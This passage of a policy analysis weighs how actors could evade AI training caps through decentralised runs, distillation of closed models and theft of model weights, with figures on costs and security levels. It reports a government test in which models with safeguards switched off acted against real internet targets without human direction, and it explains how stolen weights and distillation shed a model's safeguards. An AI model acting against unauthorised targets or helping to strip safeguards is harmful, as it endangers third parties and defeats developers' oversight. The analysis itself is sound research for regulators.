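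Together, the two examples leave room for runs 50 to 5,000 times larger than the current ones. Sevilla says this could sustain the present growth for three to six years, but at his own rate of 20 times a year, a 50-fold increase takes about 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase a little under three years. By then, if the frontier had kept growing fivefold each year, a network the size of Bitcoin would still be about 20 times behind it. His numbers therefore support his conclusion more strongly than his trend line does. Covenant-72B, which appeared three months after his forecast, fell within the range of compute he had reported.

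All of this concerns open networks of volunteers and small companies, so it is limited evidence about evasion. Sevilla expects the leading companies to stay out of internet training because they can afford efficient data centres. That reason would not apply to a company hiding from a cap, which could not build one openly. A rich evader would also not have to recruit anybody. The 75,000 H100s in Rahman's most expensive run amount to a quarter of the capacity Sevilla gives for a single Anthropic site in New Carlisle, Indiana. The $3.8 billion price and the poor return on it hold such an actor back, and neither has much to do with how fast volunteer networks grow.

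Sevilla does not see the forecast as reassuring for regulators. He expects decentralised runs to stay not far behind the frontier as chips and methods improve, and thinks they limit how small a model can be and still be covered by rules that rely on watching big data centres.

### What developers short of chips have done

The closest thing to a real test comes from China, whose AI companies have money and skilled staff but are short of chips because the United States bars exports to China of Nvidia's most advanced processors. If dispersed covert training were an attractive way around a barrier, these companies would be among the first to try it.

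Chinese companies have mostly rented restricted Nvidia chips. *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (China Money Network, 2026) quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who says the controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". A customer in Shenzhen could therefore log in to Nvidia chips in Malaysia without anyone breaking the rules. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department began reviewing the practice in August 2026. The review came after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored almost as high as the latest American systems. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted chips illegally and of using others remotely through a party in Thailand.

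There are reports of other workarounds. The news site The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of chips that intermediaries took apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* that companies including ByteDance have trained models by linking large numbers of Nvidia chips meant for desktop computers. Washington has also accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American models.

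No dispersed covert pretraining run appears to be publicly known, in China or elsewhere. Rahman discusses such runs as a hypothetical threat. The smuggling reports come closest, but they describe hidden purchases of hardware, and nothing in them suggests that DeepSeek spread the chips across many small sites.

This record fits the third step of the argument quite well. Companies that could not buy the chips they wanted looked for cheaper access to chips, and nobody is known to have hidden a training run across many sites.

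It fits the fourth step less well, because the same companies kept on pretraining. The accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek concern both copying and the chips they used to train their own models. Developers with plenty of chips also do both. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models. xAI also trained Grok 4, among the largest models of its time. For a developer trying to compete near the frontier, distillation seems to supplement pretraining rather than replace it. The claim that copying replaces pretraining is more plausible for actors who only want to use a model, but the behaviour of commercial laboratories offers little evidence about them.

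### Two limits on this evidence

A successful secret run would not be public knowledge, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, and its strength depends on how likely such a run would be to come to light. Two sites with 32 chips could easily escape notice, so the absence of known cases tells us almost nothing about runs of that size. A run on 75,000 chips at thousands of sites would involve large purchases and many employees, and it is reasonable to think that something would have leaked. However, the treaty measures that Rahman relies on to expose such a run do not exist yet. An evader could also release the model as an ordinary one and understate the compute used to train it, since regulators depend on developers' own figures.

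Another weakness of the Chinese evidence is that export controls make the best chips harder to get but do not forbid anyone to train a model. A company in Shenzhen can announce its training run and publish the result, and until recently it could legally rent Nvidia chips for the training. It had something to hide only if it had smuggled hardware or broken an American company's terms of service. Its choices show how developers behave when compute is scarce. They are much weaker evidence of how a developer would behave if its own government or a treaty had prohibited the model it wanted to train.

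The cheap legal option has since narrowed. In November 2026, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad because they expected Washington to tighten the rules. Days later, Washington introduced a rule requiring overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, according to Tang (2026) in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries with a higher risk of diversion, among them Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

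Companies that relied on renting now have a stronger motive to disguise who is renting or to split their rentals into smaller ones. If some split their rentals, that would be the first good evidence of developers dividing up training to avoid a government's attention. But a Chinese company can still train openly at home on the chips it has, so this would be a weaker test than a cap would be.

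## How much capability distillation transfers

An evader who distills a model can't easily tell in advance how good the copy will be, because the distiller has only the teacher model's text output and not its weights. American companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of using distillation on an enormous scale, but several people who train models professionally think the agencies exaggerate what it achieved.

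### What the student learns

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. Distillation originally meant training a student model to match all of a teacher model's probabilities, so that it learned the teacher's second and third choices as well as its first. Nathan Lambert, who helped to build the open Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders can't do this with commercial models, because the companies don't release these probabilities. Outsiders instead train the student to predict the teacher's finished text. Lambert thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for this, but it is now commonly called distillation too.

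The distiller collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, discards the poor answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights to make each token of the teacher's answers a little more probable. A typical dataset has about a million prompts, according to Lambert's August 2026 post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He adds that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part.

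The most valuable text for distillation is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The final answer to a hard mathematics problem gives the student model almost no help with the next problem, but the written working contains steps it can reuse. Lambert says the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning, and companies have responded by hiding or summarising their models' reasoning.

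All this assumes that the student already handles language well. Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned it on about 20 billion tokens, while Covenant-72B's contributors pretrained it on about 1.1 trillion. The teacher's answers mostly improve abilities the student gained in pretraining, so a distiller has to pretrain a base model or start from a published one.

The distiller also has to do the reinforcement learning itself. The student has to learn from its own attempts, because a teacher's attempts include many steps the student would rarely take and leave out the mistakes it makes. Generating the student's attempts takes most of the compute, as Lambert points out, so the distiller still needs its own chips even if it buys a teacher's answers.

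A strong model can also help by, for example, cleaning data or grading the student's work. Lambert doubts that grading adds much, since graders are unreliable and the strongest models cost too much to use at the volume grading requires.

### The alleged campaigns

Most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. It counts exchanges, each consisting of one request and the model's reply. In February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges. In June it told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had collected 28.8 million more between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. In September it reported much larger counts in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

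| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
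| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given | |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba's count covers some of the same period as the June letter, so the three disclosures can't simply be added together. An exchange is not necessarily a training example. Anthropic says that most of Zhipu's exchanges went on cleaning data it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training software. The counts are Anthropic's own, and it has an interest in the matter as a competitor and a supporter of chip export controls.

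The American government made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

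China's commerce ministry replied that the official American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when the trade site TechInformed reported on them.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, the former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. He calls distillation a widely used technique and the charge against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

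Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the fullest case for the defence. Its first complaint is about double standards. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna both learned from GPT models without anyone calling it theft, and the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 on Moonshot's openly published Kimi K2.5. (Cursor's use was fine-tuning of a released model, which is a different thing from harvesting a closed model's answers against its owner's terms.)

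The Fudan scholars' technical point is stronger. They argue that distillation can bring a student model close to its teacher on particular tasks but can't transfer the teacher's internal design or the engineering that makes a model cheap to run, and that Chinese developers have done original work in both areas. Their main example is DeepSeek's methods for handling long texts cheaply.

### Is distillation the "core"?

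The advisory describes distillation as "the critical core" of these companies' AI development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale is good evidence that the companies wanted the answers, but it doesn't show how much those answers contributed to a finished model's ability.

The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they date R1's release to early 2025. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, both after the stated period. Most of the other teacher models on the list also came out after R1.

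DeepSeek kept updating both models during 2025, so some of the later teachers could have contributed to the updates, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the period. The errors make the list poor evidence about where R1's ability came from, though they don't clear DeepSeek.

There is similar doubt about Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the agencies say learned from a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Kimi K3 was already drawing attention by late July, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026). Lambert thinks the timing means Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3. Anthropic's September report also casts doubt on the claim, because it mentions Fable as a target in only one distillation case, Zhipu's.

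Based on the February figures, Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. He estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, together came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. Even so, he did not consider distillation crucial to these companies. Anthropic's July count for DeepSeek is about 80 times the February one, so that part of his assessment is out of date, although DeepSeek had released a preview of its V4 model in April, before the July traffic.

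By August, Lambert thought distillation was becoming less important. Fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers used to supply a large part of a model's improvement over its base, but reinforcement learning now supplies more of it. He thinks distillation is most valuable in a field that is new to the student model. His example is research-level physics, where American models are far ahead and a first batch of their answers could get a student started.

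In a June 2026 essay, Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly provides a starting point for reinforcement learning, and that developers can do without it. DeepSeek showed this in its original R1 paper by training a reasoning model from a plain pretrained base with no reasoning examples. The result was less efficient and somewhat erratic, but it worked. Beren also points out that Western companies pay mathematicians and doctors to write out their reasoning, and sees no reason Chinese companies couldn't hire experts at home.

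The newsletter Interconnected, whose author toured the leading Chinese laboratories this year, gives a less optimistic account of that alternative. It reports that China has no developed industry selling expert data, and that one team that tried local vendors found the quality poor. The author expects a cut-off to be a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies most, because laboratories inside big technology firms have data from their parent companies. He noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the big firms distilling. Anthropic has since accused both Alibaba and Xiaomi, and Alibaba's alleged campaign is the largest of all. These accusations suggest that laboratories with rich parent companies still have reason to distill.

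Some evidence supports the agencies, too. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter blamed part of the delay on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If Beren were entirely right, such safeguards should hardly matter to a company with its own reinforcement learning. The Fudan scholars also concede that American measures could leave Chinese developers short of high-quality synthetic data for a time. However, Z.AI still released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, in November.

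Benchmark scores can't separate Chinese engineering from ability gained through distillation. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank that wants tougher defences, gives Fable 5 a score of 163 and Kimi K3 a score of 158 on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. It adds that "convergence does not establish causation". The online journal Just Security says China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That claim roughly fits the evidence and is much easier to defend than calling distillation "core". Distillation has probably saved Chinese companies a good deal of time and money, but they would still be building capable models without it.

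### What DeepSeek's students kept

The best public measurements come from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into a series of smaller Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already pretrained and published. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports their scores on three tests: AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school pupils; MATH, a broader set of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

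| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the weights a model uses for any one token. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion at a time, so the largest student needs about as much compute to run as R1 and about 21 times less storage. The student kept most of R1's ability, with scores that were 91 per cent of R1's on AIME and 87 per cent of R1's on GPQA.

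Of the three tests, MATH makes distillation look best but is the least informative, because even the smallest student scored 83.9 per cent, leaving little room to separate good models from very good ones. GPQA shows a larger loss, especially after correcting for guessing. Guessing among four options earns 25 per cent, so R1's margin over chance is 46.5 points. The 32B student kept about four-fifths of that margin, the 7B student about half and the 1.5B student less than a fifth. Distillation seems to transfer reasoning habits to small models better than knowledge, although three tests are limited evidence.

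Epoch AI also compares the students with ordinary models to estimate how much pretraining compute distillation saved. The students needed several times less compute for the same score on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Epoch AI doubts these estimates because they differ so much, so it also looks at cases that cover a wider range of abilities. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers also made other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models appear to have several times fewer weights than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

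These comparisons measure different things (one counts data and another counts weights), and Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy. It concludes that distillation can probably bring a developer close to broad frontier ability with several times less compute, but doubts that the reduction reaches tenfold. A tenfold reduction matters in its analysis because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Reductions can be much larger for a narrow skill.

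Epoch AI says in one note that DeepSeek's students learned from R1's full output probabilities, and in another that the data consisted of 800,000 examples averaging 5,000 tokens. If the first note is right, the table's R1 figures somewhat overstate what outside distillers could achieve, because they get only text.

If distillation cut an evader's training compute fivefold, matching a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would still take about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is twice California's reporting threshold and 200 times the draft treaty's cap. Distillation alone would not bring a frontier model under any of the limits. It helps someone who starts from a published model much more.

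### What the answers cost

The 800,000 examples come to about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from its alleged exchanges with Claude, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 1.5 trillion tokens, more than Covenant-72B's contributors used for pretraining.

The Fudan scholars report that DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for its V4-Pro model in April 2026, and that comparable American models cost significantly more. The table gives the bill at that price and at ten times that price, to allow for the more expensive American models.

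| Tokens | At $3.48 per million | At $34.80 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | $14,000 | $139,000 |
| 100 billion | $348,000 | $3.5 million |
| 1.5 trillion | $5.2 million | $52 million |

The cost could be higher, because distillers discard many answers and also pay for the text they send. It could also be lower, because the agencies say Chinese companies obtained bulk savings on access. Either way, the smallest dataset costs less than a tenth of the $1.6 million that Rahman estimates for the hardware of a hidden run at 10^24 FLOP. The agencies object that DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the data it obtained by distillation. The objection is fair, but 4 billion tokens at the higher price would add only about 2.5 per cent to that figure.

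Fine-tuning on the answers takes little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training uses about six operations per weight for each token. For the 4-billion-token dataset and a student of 32 billion weights, one pass takes

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP.

Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could do this in about 14 hours at full speed. With 100 billion tokens, the job would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or two weeks on the same chips. That is a fifth of the treaty's cap on post-training but above the level at which a developer would need permission. No regulator could spot such a job from its power use, so the teacher model's owner is best placed to notice it.

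### Where distillation falls short

Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. Distilled models tend to do better on familiar benchmarks than in general use, and OpenAI's mini models often fail on questions that depend on remembering facts. The White House said in an April 2026 memo, quoted by Daily AI Bites (2026), that models from unauthorised distillation campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they can look comparable on selected benchmarks.

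Choosing a good teacher model is difficult. Lambert describes many cases in which a teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse. Academic groups building open reasoning datasets have struggled to switch to the strongest models, and a smaller model often teaches better. A distiller may therefore not need access to the best model. Lambert also suspects that openly published models are easier to learn from.

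Sources disagree on whether a student model can overtake its teacher. Interconnected says it never can. Lambert's counterexample is Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus. He attributes much of that lead to good distillation from Opus. Both could be right if Sonnet's extra ability came from work that Anthropic did after distillation, with its own compute and data. An evader short of both would be unlikely to repeat that work.

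Developers can also keep their best models away from distillers. Anthropic reports no attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. Partial restrictions also had some effect. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, got degraded results, then moved to an older Claude model and to a rival company's leading one, which its staff thought less well protected. Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling access to its models altogether, because too much of its business depends on it. Distillers are therefore likely to have access to a good teacher model, but one about a generation behind what the companies use themselves.

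Training on a narrower set of answers may still transfer dangerous abilities. Anthropic says its own experiments show that a student model can improve in fields such as biology and hacking even when the answers contain little about them, because general reasoning transfers. The student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic has published no figures for this effect, so its size is unknown, but it matters for an actor who wants a model for one harmful task and would accept mediocre performance on everything else.

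### Chips still set the pace

Moonshot offers the clearest sign that a heavy distiller still needs chips. Anthropic accuses it of collecting 23 million exchanges in three months, more than any company except Alibaba. Yet people familiar with the company told The Business Times that it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Washington's November rule on overseas data centres threatens that access, and could also delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, into 2027.

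The sources are anonymous and the doubling is a forecast. They also don't say whether the slowdown would affect pretraining, reinforcement learning or the experiments that precede both. But a company that could rely on distillation for its progress would not expect losing its chips to halve its speed.

Moonshot is trying to keep up with the world's leading developers, but most evaders would not be. An evader satisfied with a model like DeepSeek's 32B student would not need an overseas data centre and could start from a base model that is free to download.

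## What stolen weights give a thief

Theft is the only way to copy a leading closed model in full, because a thief with the weights can run exactly the model its developer trained. Distillation gives an evader only part of a strong model's ability.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes weights as combining the expensive parts of training: compute, data and improvements in method. It cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rebuilding either model would take all three, but someone who had its weights would need only its architecture, which is the layout of the network the weights belong to, and enough chips to run it. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

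A thief would also escape many of the developer's safeguards. Some are classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers on the company's servers, so they don't come with the weights. Others come from training the model to refuse certain requests, but Google DeepMind (2025) warns that anyone with the weights can remove most safeguards.

Anthropic sells its Claude model Fable 5 to the public and offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations. The two models have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on rud.is. They differ in the classifiers that Anthropic runs around them. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5's.

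Stolen weights would also let a thief get around the defences against distillation. Companies hide their models' reasoning and output probabilities, but a thief running the model could record both and use them to train a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which would fit on an ordinary portable drive. Anthropic says its own weights take up several terabytes. RAND thinks this size helps the defender, since copying so much data is easier to notice or block than copying a document. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems for that reason. Once a copy is out, though, the owner can't recall it. Barnett thinks the authorities might stop a small group from passing weights on, but could hardly confirm that they had.

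### How much a theft saves

Ord's argument that a thief saves only a shrinking training cost, and still has to pay for inference, assumes that training compute stalls at about GPT-4's level. RAND's figures allow a rough check. It puts the cost of inference at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, so $5 per million is a reasonable upper figure for a model of GPT-4's generation. If T is the training cost that the thief avoids and I is the inference bill, the theft saves this fraction of the total:

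T / (T + I)

GPT-4 cost $78 million to train. If the cost of training an equally good model fell fourfold each year, after three years it would be $78 million ÷ 64, or about $1.2 million. But training compute has kept growing. A run of 10^27 FLOP, Sacks's figure for the leading models, uses about 48 times as much compute as GPT-4's did. If chip performance per dollar improved 1.37-fold a year for four years, that run would cost about $1 billion.

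| Use of the stolen model | Inference bill | Share saved if training costs $1.2 million | Share saved if training costs $78 million | Share saved if training costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small group, 10 billion tokens in total | $50,000 | 96% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| A million people for a year, 10,000 tokens each a day | $18 million | 6% | 81% | 98% |
| The same people with 100 times the inference | $1.8 billion | under 0.1% | 4% | 35% |

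The table applies one token price throughout, although larger models cost more to run and prices fall over time. It is still accurate enough to show where Ord's argument works. A company that served the public with a stolen GPT-4-level model would save almost nothing, particularly if the model needed a lot of inference, but with a current frontier model it would save a substantial share of its costs even in the most expensive case.

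For a small group, the inference bill hardly matters. The token price is based on chips that stay busy, though, and a thief who bought 16 H100s would pay about $500,000 however few questions it asked. That would cut the saving on the $1.2 million model to about 70 per cent but make little difference to the other models.

An actor with only a few tasks can also use the model very intensively. Ord points out that someone could use 100,000 times as much inference on a small number of important problems. If an ordinary answer takes 10,000 tokens, that comes to a billion tokens per problem, or about $5,000. A GPT-4-level model might not make good use of so much inference, but the techniques for using it have improved quickly. OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

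A thief with a handful of chips can run only a few copies of a stolen model, which may be plenty for designing one weapon or planning one attack but far too few to replace a workforce. By contrast, Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run millions of copies of it.

Ord's method also values stolen weights by the cost of training an equivalent model openly, but a cap would remove that option. Rahman's most expensive hidden run costs $3.8 billion and yields roughly the equivalent of GPT-4's training. That is about fifty times GPT-4's estimated cost, although Rahman's figure covers buying the hardware, which the evader could use again. Compared with hidden training, theft looks far more valuable than Ord suggests.

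However, nobody needs to steal a GPT-4-level model, because equally good ones are free to download. An evader gains from theft only as far as the closed model is better than the best published one. The website rud.is suggests that the freely available GLM 5.3 is already as capable as Mythos 5, which would leave a thief little to gain, but it gives no comparison to support this opinion.

### Who could take them

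RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and staff of the leading AI companies. They sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each one.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
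| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each level includes the protections of those below it. The interviewees mostly agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed much more about states. RAND considers it prudent to assume that the assessments may be too low, because states often develop new methods years before anyone else learns of them.

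The cost of a theft is hard to estimate. RAND warns against using the cost of building the capability from nothing, because states reuse their tools and teams across many operations. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on such work. One more operation by an agency like these would probably cost much less than Rahman's largest hidden run. A state may not need to spy abroad if the weights belong to a company on its own territory, where RAND expects them to be significantly harder to protect.

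The leading companies do not claim they can keep out a determined state. Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that it protects the weights of its stronger models against most non-state attackers, such as cybercriminals and corporate spies. It excluded state attackers with highly advanced capabilities and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have access to the systems that process weights or can request it. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so Anthropic's stated protection seems to fall somewhat short of it. Anthropic narrowed its standard on insiders in May 2025. Before then, according to the company, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

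In the August edition of the risk report, Anthropic said more bluntly that no frontier developer, itself included, can withstand state attackers of that kind. It expected the problem to grow as it rents computing capacity from more providers whose security is uneven. A critic similarly argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are no safer than the companies that host them.

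In April, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly adopted Security Level 2+ as its standard for misuse risks. This standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2, according to a newsletter's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer welcomes the change but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement. In August, OpenAI announced stricter controls for its more capable models, including stronger protection and encryption of their weights. An outside assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3.

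Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), developers would probably need something like SL4 once a model could do the work of the few experts able to design new biological or chemical weapons, or could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations on its own.

Theft is therefore a realistic option for the best-equipped states but, if the companies are right about their defences, a poor one for most criminals. Stealing weights to avoid a reporting rule would also make little sense for a company, because theft is a serious crime and breaking the rule is a regulatory offence.

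Tighter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make it harder to get at a model without its safeguards, which may make stealing the weights more attractive. Anthropic gives this as a reason to expect more attempts at theft.

### What has leaked so far

According to RAND, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time have leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA appeared on the internet in early 2023, after the company had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024 Mistral, a French developer, confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4's performance. Its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the weights seem to have come from people who had received them legitimately, not from a break-in to the developer's systems.

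No developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an outsider stole the weights of a closed frontier model. But people can gain unauthorized access to a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling firms used Anthropic's models without permission, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable at the time. They had access to that model for about two weeks but took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Because they were using the model through Anthropic's servers, the company was able to end their access within 90 minutes of finding out, which it could not have done if they had a copy of the weights.

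The case is mildly reassuring, since the contractors used a restricted model for two weeks without reaching its weights. But that account comes from Anthropic itself, and little can be inferred from it about states. RAND reports that most advanced hacking groups remain undiscovered for years, and several national security experts told its researchers that the great majority of the state operations they knew about had never become public. LLaMA's leak became known because somebody posted the model. A government that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not notice it, since its own copy would still be in place.

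### Whether AI hacking changes the odds

RAND sorts attackers into five groups on the assumption that skill comes with money, staff and experience, and AI models weaken that link. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security levels, expects AI to give more and more help to attackers with fewer resources.

Models have since become much better at hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the Astra model had reached "Critical", which OpenAI defines as being able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, according to rud.is, a model with its safeguards off acted against real targets on the internet without human direction.

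If a criminal syndicate could use such a model freely, it might be able to attempt what RAND expected only from states, and a company at SL3 would no longer be safe from it. Two things make this harder for now. The publicly sold versions have safeguards, which the institute's testers had switched off, and developers can use each new model on their own defences first. Since developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic has had its models search for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and tests AI.

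Even so, the companies don't sound confident that their defences are keeping up. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it concluded in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, but Anthropic repeated in its August risk report that models were improving faster than defences.

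The models that would be most useful for stealing weights are also among the most worth stealing, and a thief who obtained one could use it without safeguards to help steal other weights.

### The limits of a stolen copy

A stolen model stays the same unless the thief trains it further. In February 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as its best model. By April it had a stronger one, Mythos Preview, so a thief who took the weights of Opus 4.6 in February would have been behind within two months.

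How quickly a stolen model loses value depends on how quickly other developers progress. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A developer matching a model trained on 10^27 FLOP a year earlier would need 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP at the slow end and about 1.7 × 10^25 at the fast end, where a year-old stolen model would not be worth much.

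If a worldwide halt meant that nobody could lawfully train a better model, a copy stolen just before the halt would remain close to the best in the world for years. Barnett's version of a halt would also let people keep running existing models, because it treats them as safe enough. A thief with a pre-halt model would therefore have broken no limit on training. The theft would still be a crime, and training the model beyond the treaty's post-training cap would also violate the treaty.

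If the theft is discovered, the developer's government could retaliate with prosecution, sanctions or attacks on the thief's computers, and Barnett thinks that enforcing a halt could in extreme cases take military force. These threats matter most to states and companies with a lot to lose, and much less to a criminal group beyond the reach of the victim's police. A thief who offered a public service based on the model would run a considerable risk of discovery, because customers and the original developer could compare its answers with the original's. Using the model privately would reveal much less.

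The thief also doesn't learn how to make the next model. A model may memorise parts of its training text, but its weights don't give a thief the full dataset, the training recipe or the results of failed experiments. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that such knowledge, unlike weights, can't usually be isolated in a single file. It is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and employees' memories. A state that wanted all of it would need something closer to a long espionage campaign than a single theft. But individual insights can leak easily, because a few lines of code or a short conversation may be enough to pass one on.

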